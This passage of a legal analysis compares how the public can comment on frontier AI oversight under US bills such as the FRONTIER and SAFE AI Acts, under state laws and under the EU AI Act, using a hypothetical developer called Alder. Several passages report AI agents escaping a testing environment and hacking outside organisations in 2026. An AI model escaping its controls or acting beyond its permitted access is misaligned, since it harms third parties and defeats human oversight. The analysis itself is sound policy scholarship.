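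Some of the most useful documents wouldn't have to be published. If an IVO discovers that its earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, it must send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days. The publication duty covers regular assessment reports, but not these supplemental reports or the IVO's later opinion on whether the developer's fixes are good enough. People could therefore read that Alder had passed in March without learning that the IVO found in May that the result was no longer valid.

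The bill also exempts assessment reports and supporting materials from FOIA. This exemption may have an easily fixed drafting flaw. A new secrecy statute must cite FOIA's Exemption 3, and the bill doesn't, so a requester could argue that the clause doesn't work. The government would reply that Congress's intention is obvious and that Exemption 4 protects trade secrets anyway.

The FOIA clause doesn't cover reports of safety incidents, so the ordinary exemptions would apply to them. Members of the public could also submit incident reports. The Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review the public's. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that employees could use this channel but that the bill wouldn't protect them from losing their jobs. The Great American AI Act draft included whistleblower protection.

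### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. If the order arrived on March 1, Alder would have until March 11 to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. Alder could see everything the Secretary had relied on, which is more than LTV got in its pension dispute.

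The provisional order would expire after 45 days at most, in mid-April. To keep the restriction, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with new findings.

Only the developer has a right to a hearing. The Secretary has to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions. Congress would get a copy of a provisional order within three days, but the public might wait six weeks for an official explanation of the restriction on Alder's model. If the provisional order expired, the Secretary wouldn't have to publish it.

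Lifting one of these orders is the closest the bill comes to approval of a safety case. Alder could train a stronger safeguard, submit evidence that it works and ask for permission to deploy the model again. The Secretary would have to answer within 14 days and give written reasons. In substance, the Secretary would decide whether Alder had made a convincing case for safety. The decision is probably licensing under the APA, so there would be no comment period, and 14 days would be too short for a normal one.

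These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop the government from using an export control letter for the same purpose, as it arguably did in June 2026. It might not stop a letter based on a different concern, such as a foreign army getting access to the model.

### Lawsuits under the FRONTIER Act

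The US Attorney General and state attorneys general who had opted in could sue developers for breaking the reporting and assessment requirements. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued. A developer could challenge a final emergency order in the federal trial court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary made it final.

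The only lawsuit the bill creates for people injured by a model, or for the families of those killed, is against the auditor (the IVO) for willful misconduct. They would need clear and convincing evidence, and the IVO would otherwise be immune from claims over a catastrophe. The bill doesn't give outsiders a right to make the Secretary act against a model. Outsiders with standing could still challenge a final regulation under the APA, for instance if the Under Secretary had skipped the comment period.

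### Bills that would let the government stop a release

Other federal proposals would give the government more control over ordinary releases. The last column of this table applies if Congress doesn't separately require public comment.

| Proposal | Control over a release | Likely comment under the APA |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | The government must approve it | On binding general criteria, not each approval |
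| SAFE AI Act draft (December 2026) | The government can block it | On binding safety standards, not each decision |
| Senate negotiators' draft (September 2026) | The government can block it | On binding general requirements, not each decision |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill (2025) | The developer must take part in federal testing | On binding rules for the testing program |
| Romney's bill (2024) | The government reviews the model first | On required testing standards, not each review |

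Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Of these bills, it is the closest to the running example, in which an AI office must approve each safety case. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system that relies on independent verification organizations (IVOs) to evaluate models. Allowing Alder to release its model based on an IVO's evaluation would still be licensing, not rulemaking.

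Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and later a discussion draft. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority". According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

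If Alder needs approval before releasing a model, the office always makes a decision that someone could comment on or challenge. If the Secretary can only block releases, Alder may be able to go ahead when the Secretary does nothing. An advocacy group would then have trouble finding a decision to comment on, and courts rarely review an agency's choice not to act. The group would have a stronger position if the final bill required a written finding that each model meets the standards.

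The standards themselves would almost certainly be rules. The SAFE draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. If CAISI imposed one limit on every developer, it would normally have to take public comment. If it negotiated a separate limit with each company, it would have a good argument that each limit was an order rather than a rule. Most of the draft's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, which should be enough time to take comment on those that apply to every developer.

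In November, Trahan also produced a revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte did not formally sponsor. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the government block dangerous models but is still the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. The public would therefore have fewer general standards to comment on than under the SAFE draft. Unlike the July version, the revised act would not override stronger state laws.

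### Earlier proposals in the Senate

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care that would require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary could have asked a company for proof that it was taking those steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

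A company's proof could look a lot like a safety case. But the Secretary might never formally accept it if the Secretary only asked for it and then decided not to block the model. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. A developer that didn't meet the program's obligations couldn't deploy an advanced model and would face penalties of at least $1 million a day, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. Some of the tests would be classified.

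The bill would require Alder to have its model tested, but if Alder cooperated and the model did badly, the ban on deployment wouldn't necessarily apply. The bill therefore doesn't clearly create an approval system. The program is partly meant to inform the design of a permanent system. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight. The program would also have to develop options for controlling superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

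Mitt Romney's lapsed U.S. Senate bill came closer to requiring approval of a safety case, because it would have created an office to review a model's safeguards before deployment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the public could have commented on the testing standards set under the bill but not on whether a particular model had met them.

Other members of Congress have proposed less complete schemes. A House bill from July 2026 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell released principles in October that include federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

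### The state laws

California's SB 53, which passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Any company that releases a new frontier model must publish a report on it at or before release. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and members of the public can report them too. Developers can redact trade secrets and security information from what they publish, but must explain the redactions. The July FRONTIER Act copies many of these provisions.

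The law doesn't require a state official to approve the framework or the report before a model goes on sale. Only the state attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, though employees can sue over retaliation for reporting a danger. A Californian who finds a mistake in a developer's report can tell the company, the press or the state, but has no right to an answer.

New York's RAISE Act also relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports, but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Trahan's office groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 as closely related. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties like these on developers. It would also have stopped states from requiring developers to get outside approval before a release as a way to reduce catastrophic risk. That version would therefore have ruled out a state safety case regime,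 with or without public comment. The Great American AI Act draft had a narrower limit, a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

California came closer to controlling releases in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to the California State Assembly, it would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a Board of Frontier Models. Developers would have had to assess the risks and put safeguards in place, and outside auditors would have checked their work. The bill would not have required the state to approve each model.

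If a state created an approval system, its administrative law, not the APA, would determine whether the public could comment. A model released nationwide could then be subject to a comment period in one state but not in another.

### Should Congress exempt model licensing from notice and comment?

Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* proposes that Congress exempt model licensing from notice and comment. If individual approvals are already orders rather than rules, the exemption would change very little for them.

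The exemption would still remove some legal risk, mainly for approvals that might look like rules, such as one covering open weights and anything other companies built from them. Congress would have to make the exemption explicit, because under section 559 of the APA a later statute changes the Act's requirements only if it does so expressly.

A broad exemption from public comment could cover much more. If it applied to everything the office did "in connection with licensing", the office might claim that it covered the numerical risk limit, the list of required tests and the exemption for small models. The public would normally have a right to comment on those decisions. Congress has already enacted an even broader exemption for export controls.

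Speed is the best reason for a broad exemption, since the office might need to change a required test within days if attackers found a way around it. But the good cause exception already covers emergencies, and the office can issue nonbinding guidance at any time. Skipping comment is harder to justify for a limit that will apply to every developer for years.

Congress could exempt individual approvals from public comment but still require it for the general standards. The statute might read: "An approval under this Act is a license, and section 553 of title 5 does not apply to it. Section 553 applies to every binding standard that the office uses to decide applications." This would give Mark and Scher most of the certainty they want for individual releases, and the public could still comment on how much risk is acceptable.

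### The case for and against mandatory vetting

Supporters of mandatory vetting think companies have had enough chances to regulate themselves. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to the Senate after AI agents escaped human control in several incidents that summer. They asked for safety standards set by the government and for mandatory, independent evaluations before companies use or release advanced models. They argued that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose.

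Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, compares AI with social media, where Congress let companies regulate themselves and, in his view, failed. He supports putting independent monitors inside AI companies. Maloy makes the more modest argument that companies should have to show they have "done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use.

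The incidents are good evidence that a company's own checks can fail, but weaker evidence that a government office would do better, since it would need people who understand the models well enough to spot what the company missed. Independent auditors might catch many of the same problems without the power to delay a release. But without that power they couldn't stop a company from releasing a model despite their warnings, which is the strongest reason to involve the government.

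Opponents worry about slowing useful technology and about acting before anyone knows which rules work. Newsom wrote in his veto message that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he thought SB 1047 rested on too little evidence about what AI systems can do. He also objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when a smaller one could be just as dangerous. That objection also applies to the FRONTIER Act, which covers only models trained with a very large amount of computing power.

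Licensing can also protect established companies. Alder can afford a team to prepare a safety case and wait two months for an answer, but a new competitor might run out of money. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly supported licensing powerful models in 2023, and Washington later became much more worried about overregulation. A company's support is a reason to check who could meet the requirements most easily, but it doesn't make licensing a bad idea. Companies have also pushed for weaker laws. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October 2026 could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

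Mandatory vetting wouldn't by itself give the public a say. Government evaluators could test Alder's model, find a serious flaw and make Alder fix it without anyone else hearing about it. The September letter calls for transparent evaluations but not for public comment on individual models. The government-set standards it demands would probably allow more public participation, because an agency would normally have to take comment before binding every developer to them.

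## What part does the public have under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to approve a general-purpose AI model before its release, so there is no approval for the public to comment on. The developer decides whether its model is safe enough. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can then check the developer's work, fine the developer or order the model off the market. Outsiders had a chance to comment on some of the general rules but have no right to comment on a particular model's safety file.

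The Act's chapter on general-purpose models does not require checks before sale, unlike its rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover particular uses such as sorting job applicants. Companies that make high-risk systems will have to show that each one meets the Act's requirements before they sell it, and for a few kinds of system an outside body may have to do the checking.

### From notification to fines

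If Alder wants to release its next model in Europe, its duties would come from the European Union's AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act. Systemic-risk models carry extra duties because of their capabilities or reach. Under Article 52, Alder must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, but it doesn't have to invite comment on them.

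Article 53 requires Alder to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. (This office is real, unlike the US office in the earlier examples.) Alder must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. The summary could help a novelist find out whether Alder used pirated books, but it would contain little about safety.

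Under Article 55, Alder must test its systemic-risk model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. None of these duties requires Alder to wait for a response from the Commission before releasing the model.

The Commission can ask for more information. It can evaluate the model under Article 92 if the answers don't settle whether Alder is complying, or to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to the model's weights, source code and servers. The Commission can also make Alder switch off its logs so that the company can't watch the testers. Outside experts may run the tests, but they must be independent of Alder and keep what they learn confidential.

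If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can tell Alder to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can also fine a developer that breaks the rules or refuses access. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also evaluate a model before its release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In urgent cases, the 2026 regulation lets it keep a model off the market if the model poses a risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. Like the SAFE AI Act draft in Congress, this creates a power to block a release, so outsiders again have no decision to comment on if the Commission does nothing.

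### How the Commission has used its powers

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office had by then held technical talks with developers for a year, and it still prefers to start with such talks.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, didn't say which companies had received them.

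The most serious test so far came from two incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during testing. In September, a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) has the full statement). Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office thought these weren't enough and sent formal requests.

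*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. By early December it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. But a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

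The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission could reply that a developer must consider such an incident when it assesses the risks of a model it sells. That argument seems stronger for a model that the company had already released, or released soon afterwards, than for one it never released.

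The public has learned about these exchanges mainly from journalists and officials' speeches. A security researcher who knew something useful about the Hugging Face attack could write to the AI Office, but the office never published its questions for outsiders to answer.

### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 of the Act sets the confidentiality rules for whatever Alder sends the Commission. It binds the Commission, national regulators, the outside bodies that check high-risk systems, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, including the experts who test models. According to the European Commission, members of the scientific panel, outside experts who advise the AI Office, also sign a declaration of confidentiality before they start work. Article 78 doesn't stop Alder from publishing its own safety file.

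According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, officials must protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. They must also protect inspections and investigations, public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. These protections therefore cover both Alder's trade secrets and the details of how to get past its safeguards.

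The Act's confidentiality rules have exceptions. The protection for trade secrets doesn't apply where the EU's trade secrets directive allows disclosure, for example when someone exposes wrongdoing to protect the public. Authorities can still exchange information and issue warnings, so if the AI Office found that anyone could remove Alder's safeguards with a single sentence, it could warn hospitals without publishing the sentence. People must still give evidence when national criminal law requires it, and the Commission can share confidential material with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it.

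Article 78 also requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need and to delete it once they no longer need it. This reduces the risk of a leak, but a historian or journalist who asks the Commission for a file years later could find that it no longer exists.

### The Model Report

The EU's closest equivalent to a safety case is the Model Report, which comes from the Code of Practice and not directly from the Act. The Code is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta isn't on the list, so it has to show its compliance another way.

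*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the report must contain. The report has all four parts that Buhl and colleagues find in a safety case. Alder would state how much risk it considers acceptable, argue that its model stays within that limit, provide its test results, and list the conditions under which the argument would no longer hold. For each relevant test, it would include at least five randomly chosen examples of what testers asked and how the model responded. It would also describe the limits of its safeguards and its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

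The AI Office gets the full report, without redactions unless a national security law requires them. But Alder only has to send it by the time the model goes on the market. If the office thinks Alder is acting in good faith, Alder can send a shorter interim report and take up to 15 more business days to finish the full one. If Alder released its model on Monday, March 1, 2027, the full report might not arrive until March 22, three weeks later.

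Alder would have to update the report if it learned something that seriously undermined its argument, such as a new way around its safeguards. For its most capable models, it would normally send an updated report at least every six months. If Alder deliberately changed a model enough to require an update, it would have to finish the new report before releasing the change.

The duty to publish is much narrower. Signatories have to publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must include a high-level description of the results and the safeguards, but Alder can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its safeguards less effective. Alder doesn't have to publish a summary if the model is at least about as safe as one it has already assessed, under criteria in the Code. The Code sets no deadline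 for the summary and doesn't require Alder to answer people who find mistakes in it.

The developer chooses how much influence outsiders have on its decision to release a model. Under the Code, Alder has to tell the AI Office whether and how outsiders other than independent evaluators affect that decision, but it could comply by writing that they don't.

Some campaigners think the AI Office also relies too heavily on what developers tell it. Uuk summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, for instance about computing power and test results. Public comments could help check test results, because an outside statistician might notice that a test was too small. They would help much less with checking how much computing power Alder had used, because that requires access to its records.

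### Is there any point at which outsiders can comment?

No step in the process invites the public to comment on one model's file.

| Step | What the Commission gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Notification (Article 52) | Notice that a model has reached or will reach the threshold | The model's name on a list |
| Documentation (Article 53) | The technical file, if it asks | A summary of the training content |
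| Risk assessment (Article 55 and the Code) | The Model Report, from signatories | Sometimes a summary |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Access to the model | No right to take part |
| Fine proceedings (Article 101) | The developer's written defence | No right to reply or see the file |

Before it fines Alder, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The response can be up to 50 pages long, not counting evidence. Alder can also see the documents behind the findings, with business secrets removed. A few of its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full versions if they agree not to share them, much as they would under a US protective order. The regulation gives none of these rights to a safety group or to someone whose computer the model hacked.

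A company that builds its own product on Alder's model gets slightly more. It can complain to the AI Office that Alder has broken the Act. If the complaint leads to proceedings and the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, the Commission must let the company give its views before closing the case. This is the nearest thing in the process to a right to comment, but only the company that complained has it, and it would mostly help with disputes between businesses.

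Anyone else can still send the AI Office information. Its complaint tool is open to individuals as well as companies, according to a Commission press release in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, and it has a separate tool for whistleblowers. A complaint might start an investigation, but the Act gives a person who reports a flaw in Alder's safety tests no right to a reasoned answer.

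An outsider could also try to persuade one of the 60 members of the scientific panel, which can send the AI Office a formal alert under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU. The alert can lead to an evaluation. This route might work well for a biologist with strong evidence and the right contacts. Civil society groups have seats on another body, the Advisory Forum, which met for the second time in November 2026. According to Uuk, its members heard about the AI Office's enforcement work and discussed whether to advise on AI companions or agents. The Forum's role is therefore to give general advice, not to review one company's file.

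### Could someone request Alder's file?

The best remaining option is to request a copy under a 2001 regulation on access to documents. EU citizens and residents can request documents that EU institutions hold, including ones that companies have sent them, without giving a reason. An institution normally has 15 working days to answer and can take another 15. If it refuses, the requester can ask it to reconsider, which has the same time limits, and then go to court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

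The Commission can refuse to release a document if disclosure would harm public security. It can also refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. That override doesn't apply to the public security exception, so if disclosing a jailbreak would endanger the public, the Commission could withhold it even if people had a good reason to read it.

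The closest precedent is *PTC Therapeutics International v. European Medicines Agency* (2020), from the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. PTC had won conditional approval for Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Another drug company asked the agency for PTC's report on a clinical trial. The agency decided to release most of it and black out details such as batch numbers and references to PTC's discussions with the US FDA. PTC sued to keep the whole report secret.

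PTC argued that the law should presume such reports to be confidential. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, an adviser to the Court, agreed, but the judges didn't. They held that an agency may sometimes rely on a general presumption of confidentiality but never has to. PTC therefore had to explain which passages would harm it if released, and how, and show that the risk was reasonably foreseeable and not merely hypothetical, which it hadn't done. On the same day, the Court rejected a similar challenge from MSD Animal Health over safety studies for Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs.

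A Model Report resembles PTC's trial report in some ways. In both, a company tries to convince a regulator that its product is safe enough, using expensive tests that might help a competitor. If the Commission decided to release a redacted version of Alder's report, Alder couldn't block it just by calling the whole report a trade secret. It would have to explain how specific parts, such as a description of its monitoring system, would help a competitor.

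But PTC lost because the agency wanted to release the report, so the decision is much less useful to a requester if the Commission wants to refuse. The medicines agency had also finished reviewing Translarna before it received the request. The AI Office never approves Alder's model, so it might say that it is still supervising the company and that disclosure would interfere. Article 78 gives the Commission another argument for secrecy, although it requires officials to protect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes the access regulation. A court would probably read the two laws together, so Article 78 alone shouldn't justify withholding every page.

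The Commission would have its strongest grounds for refusing access to its files during a formal investigation. In cases about mergers, cartels and government subsidies, EU courts have let it presume that whole files are confidential, partly because the rules for those proceedings give access only to certain people. The 2026 regulation does much the same for proceedings to impose fines under the AI Act. If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI or Anthropic, a journalist who asked for the file would very likely have to wait until the case ended.

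Environmental law shows how a different statute could change the result. In *Hautala v. European Food Safety Authority* (2019), four members of the European Parliament sought access to unpublished studies on whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. EU law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information about emissions into the environment, and the General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, ruled that the studies contained such information. The AI Act has no similar presumption for evidence about dangerous capabilities. A model's answers aren't emissions in any ordinary sense, so Alder's opponents couldn't easily rely on this ruling.

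The EU courts have already ruled on a request for documents about an AI system. In 2018 Patrick Breyer, later a member of the European Parliament, asked for documents on iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tested an AI lie detector for use on travellers at borders. The General Court ruled in 2021 that the agency in charge should have considered releasing more of the general ethical and legal material, but let it keep details of the technology secret. The Court of Justice rejected Breyer's appeal in 2023. A request for Alder's file might produce a similar split, with the general reasoning released and most of the technical evidence withheld.

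Even if a request succeeded, the requester would get the report late. Alder's full report might not reach the AI Office until three weeks after the release, and the two rounds of answers can take about 12 weeks, not counting any delay or lawsuit. The requester could then publish a criticism or send it to the office, but neither Alder nor the office would have to reply.

### How outsiders helped to write the Code

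The public had a larger part in writing the Code of Practice. Article 56 of the Act required the AI Office to encourage such a code. The office asked for written views in the summer of 2024 and received almost 430 submissions. It also invited people to apply to help draft the code. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports nearly 1,000 participants. The participants included AI developers, other businesses, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups.

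The participants joined four working groups, which dealt with transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. The Commission appointed independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, to chair the groups and write the text. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. After the first draft, participants had two weeks to comment, about half the usual minimum for a proposed US rule. According to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs took comments through an online survey and working group meetings, and held separate workshops for developers.

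The final Code came out on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the date set in the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed it and confirmed in August that it was an adequate way for developers to show they were complying with the Act.

The main dispute was about the developers' workshops. In April 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that developers had privileged access to the people writing the Code. Developers could discuss the text with the chairs in these workshops, while most other participants had to submit questions in large online meetings and vote in an app on which ones the chairs should answer. The groups thought this had helped the companies weaken the Code.

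The reply is that all participants could comment in writing on the same drafts, and that developers needed extra meetings because they would have to carry out the commitments. Article 56 of the Act gives this some support. The AI Office may invite developers to "participate" in drawing up a code, whereas civil society groups and academics "may support the process".

The campaigners are right that access was unequal, and detailed discussions with the drafters are worth more than a question in a crowded meeting. It is harder to show that unequal access changed the final Code. Meta refused to sign it, which suggests that companies didn't get everything they wanted. But the third draft removed large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must assess, despite objections from civil society groups, and the final version didn't restore it. The change could reflect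 lobbying, or the chairs' view that the Code should concentrate on dangers specific to the most powerful models.

### How this compares with US notice and comment

Anyone can comment on a proposed US rule without applying in advance. The bigger difference is that a final US rule binds everyone it covers, while the Code isn't binding in itself. Even following the Code doesn't conclusively prove that a developer has complied with the Act. The Code's legal effect is closer to that of the FDA's guidance. It still has a lot of practical influence, because signing it is the easiest way for a developer to avoid arguments with the regulator.

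The chairs read the comments and described some of their main changes in the drafts. But if a chemist had told them that the Code's testing requirements missed an obvious danger, no law would have required them to respond, whereas a US agency making a rule would have had to.

The chemist also couldn't have asked a court to set the Code aside. The EU courts review only acts that have legal effects, and a voluntary text by independent experts probably has none. The chemist might have had a slightly better chance of challenging the Commission's confirmation that the Code was adequate, but would have needed standing. Under the test from *Plaumann v. Commission* (1963), someone challenging a decision addressed to somebody else must usually show that it affects them because of characteristics that set them apart from everyone else. In 1998 the Court of Justice applied this test to reject a challenge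 by Greenpeace and local residents to EU funding for two power stations in the Canary Islands. The test would probably block a claim by the schoolteacher who feared Alder's model as firmly as US standing law does.

The closest EU equivalent to a US rule in this area is the binding 2026 regulation on evaluations and fines. Before adopting it, the Commission published a draft and invited feedback, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The law firm CMS noted that the draft would let the Commission demand access to source code, weights and servers, and the final version kept those powers. The preamble gives brief reasons for the main provisions but doesn't mention or respond to the public's comments.

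If the Commission didn't answer a comment, the commenter would find it hard to challenge that in court. The EU treaties require the Commission to consult widely, but in *Atlanta v. European Community* (1999) the Court of Justice refused to extend the right to be heard in an individual case to the making of general laws. The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Bi-Metallic*, but Congress later gave the public a right to comment on most rules through the Administrative Procedure Act, and the courts enforce it. The EU has no similar general law for the Commission's rules. If the Commission fined Alder, the company could challenge the 2026 regulation, but it would normally have to find a fault in the regulation itself, since the Commission had no clear legal duty to answer the comments.
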